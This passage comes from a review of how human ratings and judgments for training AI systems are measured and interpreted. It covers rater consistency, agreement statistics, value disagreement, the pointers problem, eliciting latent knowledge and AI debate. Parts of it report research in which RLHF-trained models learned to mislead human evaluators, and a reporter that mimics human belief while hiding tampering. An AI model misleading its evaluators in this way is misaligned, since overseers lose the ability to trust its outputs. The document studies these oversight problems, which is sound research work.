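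A slip of the hand could explain a single case like that, but not why the average rating was 80 for one version of the reactor request and 65 for the other. Random variation would have left the two averages about equal, so the wording must have shifted many people's ratings in the same direction. This is a framing effect, and asking the same people the same version twice would not have revealed it.

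Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether unstable raters affect group decisions. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and recorded whether the majority considered it harmful. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of requests. (An appendix gives the number as 17, which would be 11% of the full 150.)

The new verdicts may not have been better. The researchers had counted people as inconsistent if their ratings within a theme, such as privacy, varied widely compared with random selections of their own ratings. But some requests on a theme can be much more harmful than others. By this measure, a person who scores every privacy request 90 would look more consistent than one who carefully separates trivial requests from dangerous ones. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were also harsher, by 13 points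 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve the AI systems trained on the ratings.

### Stable answers that are wrong

Some tasks easily produce stable answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot replies were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Yet different people agreed only weakly about how similar the replies were in meaning, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each person apparently kept to one way of judging similarity, but that way varied between people.

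Raters can also interpret words such as "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine one rater who takes it to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater could give the same answers every week. A program that treated their ratings as measurements of the same quality would be wrong about at least one of them, and retesting would not reveal the mistake.

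Answers can be stable without being trustworthy, and machines are an extreme example. A program that always says "yes" is perfectly stable. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), an AI model and human annotators scored the same 50 research papers twice. The model reproduced its own scores more closely than the people did, but a model can repeat the same bias on every run.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

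Some changes of answer reflect learning rather than error. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then relabelled some of the texts at the end of the project. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was only 0.44 on the same kind of scale, and 0.51 among experts. People who had learned something by then should have changed some of their labels, so perfect agreement would have meant that nobody had improved.

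Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third round to test whether people had changed their answers for considered reasons. If so, they expected the changes to last, reflective people to make more of them, and people to be able to report them. The results gave little support to any of these predictions. The odds of changing sides between the second and third rounds were five times higher for people who had already done so between the first and second. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflection hardly predicted who would change. The 16% of participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it accounted for only 19% of the changes of side between the first two rounds.

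The result about persistence is weaker than it looks. Suppose 100 people answer one dilemma three times, and 78 never change their answer, 16 answer at random each time, and 6 change their minds for good after the first round. On average, 14 people will change sides between the first two rounds, 6 for good and 8 by chance. Four of the 14 will change again in the third round, compared with 4 of the other 86. The odds of changing in the third round are therefore about eight times as high for people who had already changed, even though 43% of the original changes were permanent.

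Among people who changed their answer, the share who keep the new one is a more useful figure. If answers vary only by chance, this share will be half, as Converse's test assumed. In the example, it is 10 of 14, or 71%. Doubling the share and subtracting 1 gives the proportion of changes that were permanent, which is again 43%. The calculation works whether the noise comes from guessing or from a weak leaning, but it needs enough people who changed sides. With only 14, chance alone could produce a result like this about one time in eleven.

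Even a lasting change in people's answers may have a bad cause. Many of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered most to them, or they may have been taking short cuts because they were tired. A program should learn from the later answers if participants were working out what mattered, but from the earlier ones if they were tiring. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell these causes apart from choices alone, even over several sessions, and need to collect people's reasons as well.

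Researchers can ask people to review their own answers. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labeled how one sentence related to another and explained each label. Later they judged whether their own labels and explanations still made sense, and reviewed other annotators' as well. A label that its author rejects is probably a mistake, and one that the author defends is more likely to reflect a real difference of interpretation. Self-review misses some errors. Of 153 rejected "neutral" labels, 92 were rejected only by other annotators.

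A designer could adapt this for someone who supported Armstrong's teddy bears in March and opposed them in April. The designer would show the person both answers, in random order and without dates, and ask which one they stand by and why. Suppose they say nobody should create a creature that might suffer just to amuse its owner. If this is a considered view, it should predict their answers to other questions, such as ones about breeding animals with painful deformities. If it doesn't, they may have made it up to justify their latest answer. The designer should ask some people these other questions before showing them their two answers and ask others afterward, because people who have just stated a principle may apply it only to seem consistent.

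### Difficult cases and unfamiliar cases

The kidney studies compare clear cases with close or controversial ones. Neither they nor the study of moral dilemmas was designed to vary how unfamiliar a case is. Unfamiliarity is different from closeness or controversy, because a person can be torn over something they know well, such as whether to visit their parents at Christmas, and certain about something they had never imagined before. The kidney task was new to most participants, but it described patients by ordinary features, and after three sessions each person had judged 180 pairs described in the same terms.

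The trolley-style dilemmas are stranger, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that repeated answers to them correlated about as strongly as repeated answers to questionnaires that ask how far people agree with general moral statements. This hints that strangeness alone need not make answers unstable, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different scales and delays.

The distinction affects how much an unstable answer matters. If two options are nearly equal by a person's own standards, either answer will serve them about equally well. But if the person wavers because the case is unfamiliar, one option may be much worse by those standards for a reason they have not yet seen. The distance formula cannot detect this because it has no weight for a feature that never appeared in the earlier questions. It would ignore the brain tissue in the bears.

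Unfamiliar cases are also harder to retest. Boerstler and colleagues could hide six pairs of patients among 54 others, but few people would forget a question about a teddy bear with human brain tissue. People might repeat their first answer from memory, which would make it look more stable than it is. They would also have weeks to think about the bears between the two askings, so the retest would measure how stable their answers are about a case that is no longer new to them.

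### An experiment that separates the two

The kidney task could be adapted to vary unfamiliarity and closeness independently. After a set of ordinary pairs, participants would see pairs in which one patient has an unusual history. In the unfamiliar version, doctors have revived this patient after 40 years in frozen storage. In the familiar version, the patient has come home after 40 years abroad. The two descriptions would be equally long and give the same medical facts.

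Participants' earlier answers can't show how much weight they give to frozen storage, so the researchers would have to find each person's near-tie directly, which they could do by varying how many extra years of life the other patient would gain. If a participant favors the revived patient until the other one would gain 8 more years, a difference of 8 years is a near-tie for that person and a difference of 25 years is a clear choice. The researchers would find a separate switching point for the patient who had lived abroad. They would then measure stability with new questions, to avoid the circularity in Boerstler and colleagues' analysis.

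The invented figures below show how often a person's answers on two different days might match.

| Type of case (invented figures) | If only closeness matters | If unfamiliarity matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 97% | 97% |
| Familiar near-tie | 55% | 55% |
| Unfamiliar and clear | 97% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar near-tie | 55% | 53% |

The third row matters most because matches in near-ties are already close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, so unfamiliarity has little room to lower them. With 200 people in each group, the researchers could detect even a fall from 97% to 90% in the clear cases. They should also measure each person's switching point again on the second day. If it has moved from 8 years to 20, the person was weighing frozen storage differently, not just making random slips.

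To limit the effects of memory, the researchers could use several strange histories and ask about each one only twice, at least a month apart. They could also have half the participants read short stories about revived patients beforehand, to make the question more familiar. If these participants give more stable answers and the two halves have similar switching points on average, familiarity has probably helped people apply values they already had. If the stories also move most switching points in one direction, they may have supplied a preference as well.

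## Interpreting disagreement between respondents

Two people can each give the same answer every time they are asked and still disagree with each other. To interpret their disagreement, a designer first needs to know how much of their agreement could be due to chance, and then why they differ.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of cases on which two people give the same answer. If two people judge whether each of 100 chatbot replies is acceptable, their raw agreement is the percentage of replies they judge the same way.

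| | Second person accepts | Second person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person accepts | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| First person rejects | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 75 replies, which sounds respectable. But both accept most replies, so they would often agree even if neither had read them. If they had handed out the same numbers of verdicts at random, they would both have accepted 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of the replies and both rejected 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, which makes 71% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance agreement $p_e$:

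$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.71}{1 - 0.71} \approx 0.14.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Here it is low because the two people hardly agree about which replies are bad. Of the 30 replies that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only 5. If each had accepted half of the replies, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.5.

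Real data can be even more lopsided. In *PairPref* (2026), two people labeling data agreed on 97.75% of their judgments in one check, but chance would have produced 97.77%, so kappa was −0.01. In another check their agreement was only slightly higher, at 99.25%, but kappa was 0.985. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a comparison of four AI judges in which chance agreement was 74.7%, so raw agreement of 75% would have been barely better than chance.

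Average agreement of 75% can also hide disagreement on the questions that matter most. If people agree completely on half of a set of two-option questions and answer the other half at random, they will agree 75% of the time overall. A designer who wants to use their answers to choose between rival interpretations may need the very questions they answered at random.

*Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of people, with missing answers and with ratings on a scale, where 4 and 5 should count as closer than 1 and 5. It is

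$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole collection. Alpha is negative when people differ more about the same item than randomly chosen ratings do.

### How often people agree about AI outputs

Agreement was modest from the start, even among the researchers who designed the tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers picked the same one of four texts about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people who compared two summaries agreed 72% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. In OpenAI's *Training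 language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), one group of labelers agreed 73% of the time and another 77%.

Recent figures for experts are similar. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals who compared pieces of work from their own occupation agreed 71% of the time. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts with at least a master's degree judged 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts for each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. The large improvement in AI models between 2020 and 2026 would not make comparisons easier if both options improved. The researchers in the 2026 study also deliberately made the comparisons close by discarding weak reports and keeping the best two for each question.

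Agreement depends much more on what people have to judge. In *MKA* (2026), experts checked whether documents met factual requirements, such as containing the right figure. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people decided whether a chatbot's reply broke a stated rule, and in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) they chose the more persuasive of two arguments. The last column of the table gives kappa or alpha.

| Judgment | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
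|---|---|---|
| Whether a document meets a factual requirement (*MKA*) | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| Whether a reply broke a stated rule (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| Which research report is better (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*) | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Which argument is more persuasive (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56.0% | 0.12 |

These studies used different people and materials, but the same pattern appears within single studies. For the research reports, kappa was 0.50 on law and 0.35 on the arts. The researchers who compared summaries in 2020 agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs and 65% on the hardest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%, though we can't tell from that figure whether they had corrected mistakes or given way to a colleague.

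Some high agreement figures come from the way researchers process the answers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.89 for comparisons of chatbot replies, using a version that penalises large disagreements most. They collected three to five ratings for each pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. They acknowledge that this filtering contributed to the result. If people had only two options, any five answers would include at least three identical ones, so keeping the best three would produce perfect agreement even if everyone answered at random.

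### Four causes of disagreement

Researchers who study *human label variation* argue that many differences between annotators are legitimate and should stay in the data. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) use the term only for plausible differences, not mistakes, and note that a set of answers can contain both. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two collections of preferences about chatbot replies, which found that people disagreed on more than 30% of the examples and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely due to error.

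If carelessness causes the disagreement, people will also disagree with themselves. A survey designer can test for carelessness by repeating some questions and including a few with obvious answers. Few researchers repeat questions. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-processing research report whether annotators answered repeated questions consistently.

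When a question is ambiguous, people fill in the missing facts. Some shareholders may assume that Armstrong's teddy bears can feel pain, and others that they can't. The designer can test for this by telling one random group that the bears feel pain and another that they don't. If people then agree within each group, the original split came from different assumptions. Harvey and colleagues warn against blaming the respondents in such cases. They cite research in which managers rejected many annotators' work and refused to pay them over disagreements that probably came from the task itself.

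Respondents may also disagree because they interpret a criterion differently. Replacing a broad word such as "better" or "helpful" with narrower questions can test for this. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time on which of two replies they preferred overall, but 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged these separately. Part of the original disagreement was probably about how to combine the two qualities, although most of it remained.

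When people understand a question the same way and agree about the facts but still reach opposite verdicts, the most likely explanation is that they have different values. To test this, the designer can ask them to describe the options and then ask which trade-offs they would accept. Two people might agree that one reply is safer and the other more informative, but disagree about how much information is worth losing for the extra safety. If values are the cause, each person's choice should also fit their answers to other questions about risk. Some of these differences are minor. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that people often disagree about a reply's length or layout, or about whether the chatbot should have refused.

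### Consistent answers to different questions

A question has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in the same way for everyone. Formally, people from different groups who have the same view of the quality being measured should be equally likely to give each answer. Ratings of AI systems can fail this condition. Ghafouri and colleagues give the hypothetical example of two raters who interpret "helpful" differently.

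Suppose these two raters judge four replies to somebody whose dog has just died.

| Reply | Rater who looks for information | Rater who looks for support |
|---|---|---|
| Informative and warm | Helpful | Helpful |
| Informative and cold | Helpful | Unhelpful |
| Vague and warm | Unhelpful | Helpful |
| Vague and cold | Unhelpful | Unhelpful |

The two raters agree on only half the replies, and kappa is zero, even though both can see which replies are informative and which are warm. Their ratings differ because the first rates informativeness and the second rates warmth. A designer who wanted to measure informativeness would get perfect answers from the first rater and useless ones from the second.

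The two readings of "helpful" are rival interpretations. If the designer's examples included only the first and last replies, the raters would agree every time, and the designer might conclude that they understood the word the same way. The difference appears only when a reply is warm but uninformative, or informative but not warm.

Retests can't detect the problem, because both raters are consistent, but Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods. One is to interview people about how they understand the criterion. Another, *differential item functioning analysis*, matches people from different groups who gave similar answers overall and looks for questions they still answer differently. This needs many respondents and several questions about the same quality, so it would not work for a single question about teddy bears, but an interview would.

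### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts agree when the stakes are high. The researchers gave four AI models 90 messages, invented to read as if they came from people with mental health problems, including suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders. Three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then separately rated all 360 replies on eight qualities, using a five-point scale with a written description of each score.

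The main statistic was the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the reply explained the AI's limitations). Researchers usually consider values below 0.40 poor. The experts differed most over replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least over replies about ADHD.

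In interviews afterwards, the experts described different clinical philosophies. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was usually satisfied if it couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never seek help. Expert C stressed how much users differ in culture and circumstances. C gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A was content if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A's average score for boundaries was 3.8 and C's was 2.1.

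Alpha for boundaries was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as a sign that when one expert scored a reply high, the others scored it low, but a steady difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one expert gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither expert distinguished between the replies. Expert C was close to this pattern, giving 92% of the replies a 2. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was also slightly positive, so the experts' scores probably rose and fell together a little.

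Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts disagreed about values and that more training would not have helped. The interviews make this plausible, but A and C may also have read the criterion differently. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could have asked both experts whether each reply stated that it came from an AI, and then whether it should have. The experts would surely have agreed on the first question. Each expert also rated each reply only once, so the researchers can't tell how much of the variation was carelessness. And with only one expert for each philosophy, they can't tell whether a difference in ratings came from the philosophy or from one expert being generally stricter or more lenient.

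Experts sometimes agree about emotional subjects. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated what AI replies did for people who wanted emotional support. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user, but only 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user. Whether a reply is soothing is a narrower question than whether it is good.

Averaging the psychiatrists' scores would not settle their dispute, because a 4 from A and a 2 from C average to 3, a score that neither expert thinks the reply deserves. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical philosophy before they start rating, so that researchers can separate the ratings by philosophy.

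### More than one acceptable answer

Some disagreements exist only because the question allowed one answer. When annotators disagreed about toxic comments, *ToxiREX* (2026) used a separate category for cases in which the other answers were also correct. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 when other territories joined, so both years are defensible. A program that learns only the most popular answer will treat the other as a mistake.

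Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians about 107 questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each question with three AI replies and could accept any number of them. For 79% of the questions, at least two replies were each accepted by two or more participants, so training on a single winner would discard all but one of these replies.

The finding that 79% of the questions had two or more replies with majority support is weaker evidence of a hidden consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they saw. If they had accepted that many at random, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The researchers also counted the questions for which all three participants accepted at least two of the same replies. There were 23, and random acceptance would have produced about 20.

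Individual participants' choices are better evidence. In 70% of their judgments, participants accepted more than one reply to the same question, and they explained their choices in writing. If they had been forced to pick one, two people who found the same two replies acceptable could have picked different ones and appeared to disagree. Someone surveying shareholders can avoid this by asking which plans for the company they could accept before asking which they prefer.

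### What a split verdict shows

Suppose half of the shareholders want the company to make the bears and half don't, and the designer has ruled out carelessness, ambiguity and different readings. The case may be undetermined, meaning that nobody's values settle it and each person could have answered either way. Or each person's values may settle it, with some in favor of making the bears and others against. Gruber and colleagues draw a similar distinction between variation in one annotator's labels and variation across annotators. Labels for a case can vary widely across annotators even if each annotator would give it the same label every time.

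A single survey can't distinguish between these possibilities, but repeating it can help. The table shows how often two answers would match in three imaginary groups if memory had no effect.

| Shareholders | Same person asked twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone could go either way | 50% | 50% |
| Half lean each way and follow their leaning 80% of the time | 68% | 50% |
| Half are settled each way | 100% | 50% |

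If $p$ is a person's probability of answering "yes", the gap between the two columns is always twice the variance of $p$ across the group. A gap of zero means that two people's answers differ no more often than one person's answers do when the question is repeated.

A large gap shows that people differ reliably, but not that their values are the reason, since someone can stick to an answer they first reached by chance. The designer should check whether people's views on related matters such as animal suffering or the use of donated tissue predict their verdicts on the bears. If they do, values probably explain at least part of the split. If only the first analogy that people heard predicts their verdicts, the analogy may have settled a case that their values left open. A small gap is ambiguous too, because people may waver over a case that their values would settle if they understood it better.

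The two explanations have different consequences for a program that learns from a crowd. If the shareholders' values differ, each has a real preference to learn. A program that serves one shareholder should ask that shareholder, because the majority's answer could be wrong for almost half of them. If the case is undetermined, as it may be when a word has open texture, asking the shareholder would not reveal an existing preference.

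### What unanimity shows

Even a small group is unlikely to agree unanimously by luck. If ten people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, they would all give the same answer only about once in 500 attempts. But Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree even when they are wrong, because they all misunderstand the concept or follow the same unclear instruction. Shareholders who have never met anything like the bears, and who all read the same description of them, are likely to fill the gaps in similar ways.

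The near-perfect agreement in *MKA* shows that the requirements were clear, but not that they were correct. Each requirement stated what the document should contain, so the experts mostly had to check whether it was there. If a requirement had specified the wrong figure, they could have agreed just as closely while marking correct documents as failures.

Even when everyone gives the same answer to a single question, they may not be responding to that question. Kappa is undefined when everyone gives the same answer to everything, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides by zero. The designer therefore needs to include some cases that people should answer differently. If shareholders reject the bears but accept an ordinary toy, they are at least not rejecting every new product. If they also reject otherwise identical bears without brain tissue, the tissue can't be the whole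 reason.

Unanimous answers are more convincing when people give them for different reasons. Suppose that dog owners, live-in carers and the families of tissue donors all reject the bears, each group for reasons drawn from its own experience. A misleading comparison with pets could explain the dog owners' answer, but probably not the other two. If all three groups instead say that the bears would suffer, their agreement depends on one factual belief that none of them can check.

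## Asking about outcomes people cannot evaluate

People can know what they value and still be unable to tell whether an outcome fits those values. A company's shareholders might all agree that it shouldn't make teddy bears that could suffer, yet have no way to find out whether the bears could. The same problem arises when someone has to approve a plan too long to check, a proof too difficult to follow, or a future that works in ways they have no words to describe.

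In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while the owner watches through a camera. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the camera shows the same picture as before. The owner wants the real diamond, so learning this hidden fact would settle their verdict.

Other cases involving the diamond are hard even though no fact is hidden. If somebody replaced the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms, one by one over many years, the owner could know every detail and still wonder whether it was the same diamond, because "the same diamond" is an unsettled concept. The owner might also be torn between two locks, one slightly cheaper and the other slightly stronger, because the choice is a near-tie.

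### The pointers problem

People can only judge what they believe a description refers to. The survey respondents who supported the Monetary Control Act, for example, were judging an imagined law against inflation. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), AI safety researcher John Wentworth explored what this means for machines that learn values.

Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news, and none of the pictures show it. He would rank this world about the same as one without the genocide, although he would much prefer the second. If a few pictures of other worlds include news reports of mass graves, he will rank those worlds low. The AI may then conclude that he wants genocides kept out of the news.

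Wentworth treats the person as someone who maximises expected utility. Let $Z$ be the true state of the world, including the parts that nobody sees, and let $u(Z)$ be its value to the person. After reading a description $D$, the person cannot report $u(Z)$, only

$$\mathbb{E}[u(Z) \mid D],$$

the average value of the worlds that the description might fit, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Suppose a world without a genocide is worth 100 to someone and a world with one is worth 0. If the pictures leave this person thinking there is a 2% chance of a hidden genocide, both worlds get a score of 98. The person will give the same scores tomorrow, and they are sincere, but one of them is wrong by 98 points.

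Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem, because they would have to predict each action's consequences. Some actions may not even fit their understanding of the world. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which premodern thinkers might not have been able to fit into theirs. Someone could describe it to them through consequences they understood, such as children who never get a certain disease, but they would then be judging only the consequences described.

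People can also care about things that do not exist. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts for an AI to help. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the concepts that a person's values depend on. Watching what people do won't solve it either, because a person's choices cannot show how much they care about the happiness of strangers whom those choices will never affect.

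Wentworth's rankings could be interpreted as a preference for "no genocides" or for "no genocides in the news." The AI could easily find out which is right by asking whether he would prefer a world with an unreported genocide or one with a smaller genocide that the newspapers covered. But to ask this about a real plan, the AI would have to tell him about the genocide that the pictures didn't show.

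### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI system may have the information that the person lacks. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the vault's AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief swaps the real one for a fake, its calculations must represent the swap somewhere. The owner wants to add a *reporter*, a component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

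To train the reporter, people have to label examples with the right answers, which they can do only for plans simple enough to understand. Two very different reporters would fit those labels. A *direct translator* puts what the calculations represent into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two disagree only when the camera misleads people, and people would label those cases wrongly. This ambiguity underlies Friedl and colleagues' proof.

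Occasional labeling mistakes make the problem worse, because training would then favor the human simulator. If people label 1,000 plans and get 10 wrong, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 990.

One remedy is to find labellers who know more. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the operator exploits flaw 9 in the camera's software, while an observer checks only for flaws 12, 17 and 90. The operator's label would rule out a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that checks for every flaw a human could think of. That reporter would match all the operators' labels and still miss tampering that no human could understand.

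The more recent *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on oversight of varying quality, in the hope that the model will later answer as it would for an ideal evaluator.

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and leave out borderline cases like the replaced atoms. Even a perfect reporter would therefore give the owner only the facts, and the owner would still have to decide what to do about them.

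### Judging long answers and computer code

Researchers measure how well people evaluate things they can barely check by using questions with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 freelancers three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They saw the passage and an AI model's argument for one of the answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In a second task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

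The evaluators judged model outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. For the passages, the researchers trained one model with a reward based on people's judgments of similar answers and another with a reward based on general chatbot preferences.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate before training | Error rate after training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
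|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators who tossed a coin would have been wrong 50% of the time, so in one condition they did worse than chance.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object that the training was unrealistic. The program that calculated the rewards for the passage task was never given the passages. The model was given extracts so short that 86% to 88% of them lacked enough information to answer the question. When they fixed these problems in the general-reward condition and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence of what normal training does. But Chandna and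 colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and their criticism does not change how often people misjudged the original outputs.

### More time and more advice

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave evaluators much more time in *Confirmation bias*. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers read an AI system's answer, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by the same AI.

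The list did not help, as people who received it got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those who did not. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so the freelancers would have done about as well by accepting all of them. Their research made them more confident, on average, that the AI was right, even when it was wrong. Ten other people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers also scored 73%, and the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers lowered the others' scores, but the result is a reason to test whether they did.

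In an earlier experiment by the same group, 192 people first guessed the answers to four questions and then discussed them with a chatbot that was right about three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the chatbot's 75%. Half of them had first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, where an evaluator is most useful.

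These results are less encouraging than those of a 2022 study in which people who talked to a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the study's data, they found that on factual questions people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. People who did well may have answered when they knew the answer and trusted the chatbot when they didn't, which works only while people know things that the AI does not.

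People may also be unable to tell which cases they will misjudge. In one study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an AI agent's work first estimated how long each task would take them to do on their own. Their estimates were similar for the tasks they later judged correctly and those they misjudged.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. In the first experiments with human judges, short debates did not help people answer questions about long passages, but debate worked better than advice from a single AI when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see.

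Two more recent studies compared debate with a single adviser on subjects where many people start with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged factual claims about the disease. They could question the AI systems, and completed 448 sessions with each kind of help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Each judge saw only one debate.

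| Claims | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In COVID-19 sessions where judges started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% of judges were still right at the end. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20 points with an adviser and by 10 with a debate.

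The 16-point gain in the bottom half of the table could partly be luck, because these judges happened to start below 50% and would probably have improved just by guessing again. Based on the percentages, there were apparently 92 of them, and 92 people guessing at random would score at least 57.6% about one time in 11. The evidence is stronger if we include two other groups in the same study, who read a debate before discussing it with other people or with AI systems. Across all three groups, about 320 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% after the debate, which is hard to attribute to luck.

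The discussions that followed barely changed judges' accuracy, which went from 63% to 62%. Combining judges' separate votes and giving more weight to the confident ones worked better, with 65% of group decisions correct. Confidence was fairly informative in this study. Judgments were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when the judge's confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

Both studies also compared debate with a weak alternative, a single adviser assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. An ordinary AI system argues for whichever answer it considers right. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which debate or any similar method had helped human judges do better than they did with a modern AI adviser that chose its own side.

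Debate can also reward good presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story, without seeing the story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in various styles designed to exploit biases in human judgment. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent person. They used only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average style of argument probably has a smaller effect.

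Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, and the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in the same two. The difference may be due to those two mysteries being easier rather than to speaking order.

### From known answers to questions of value

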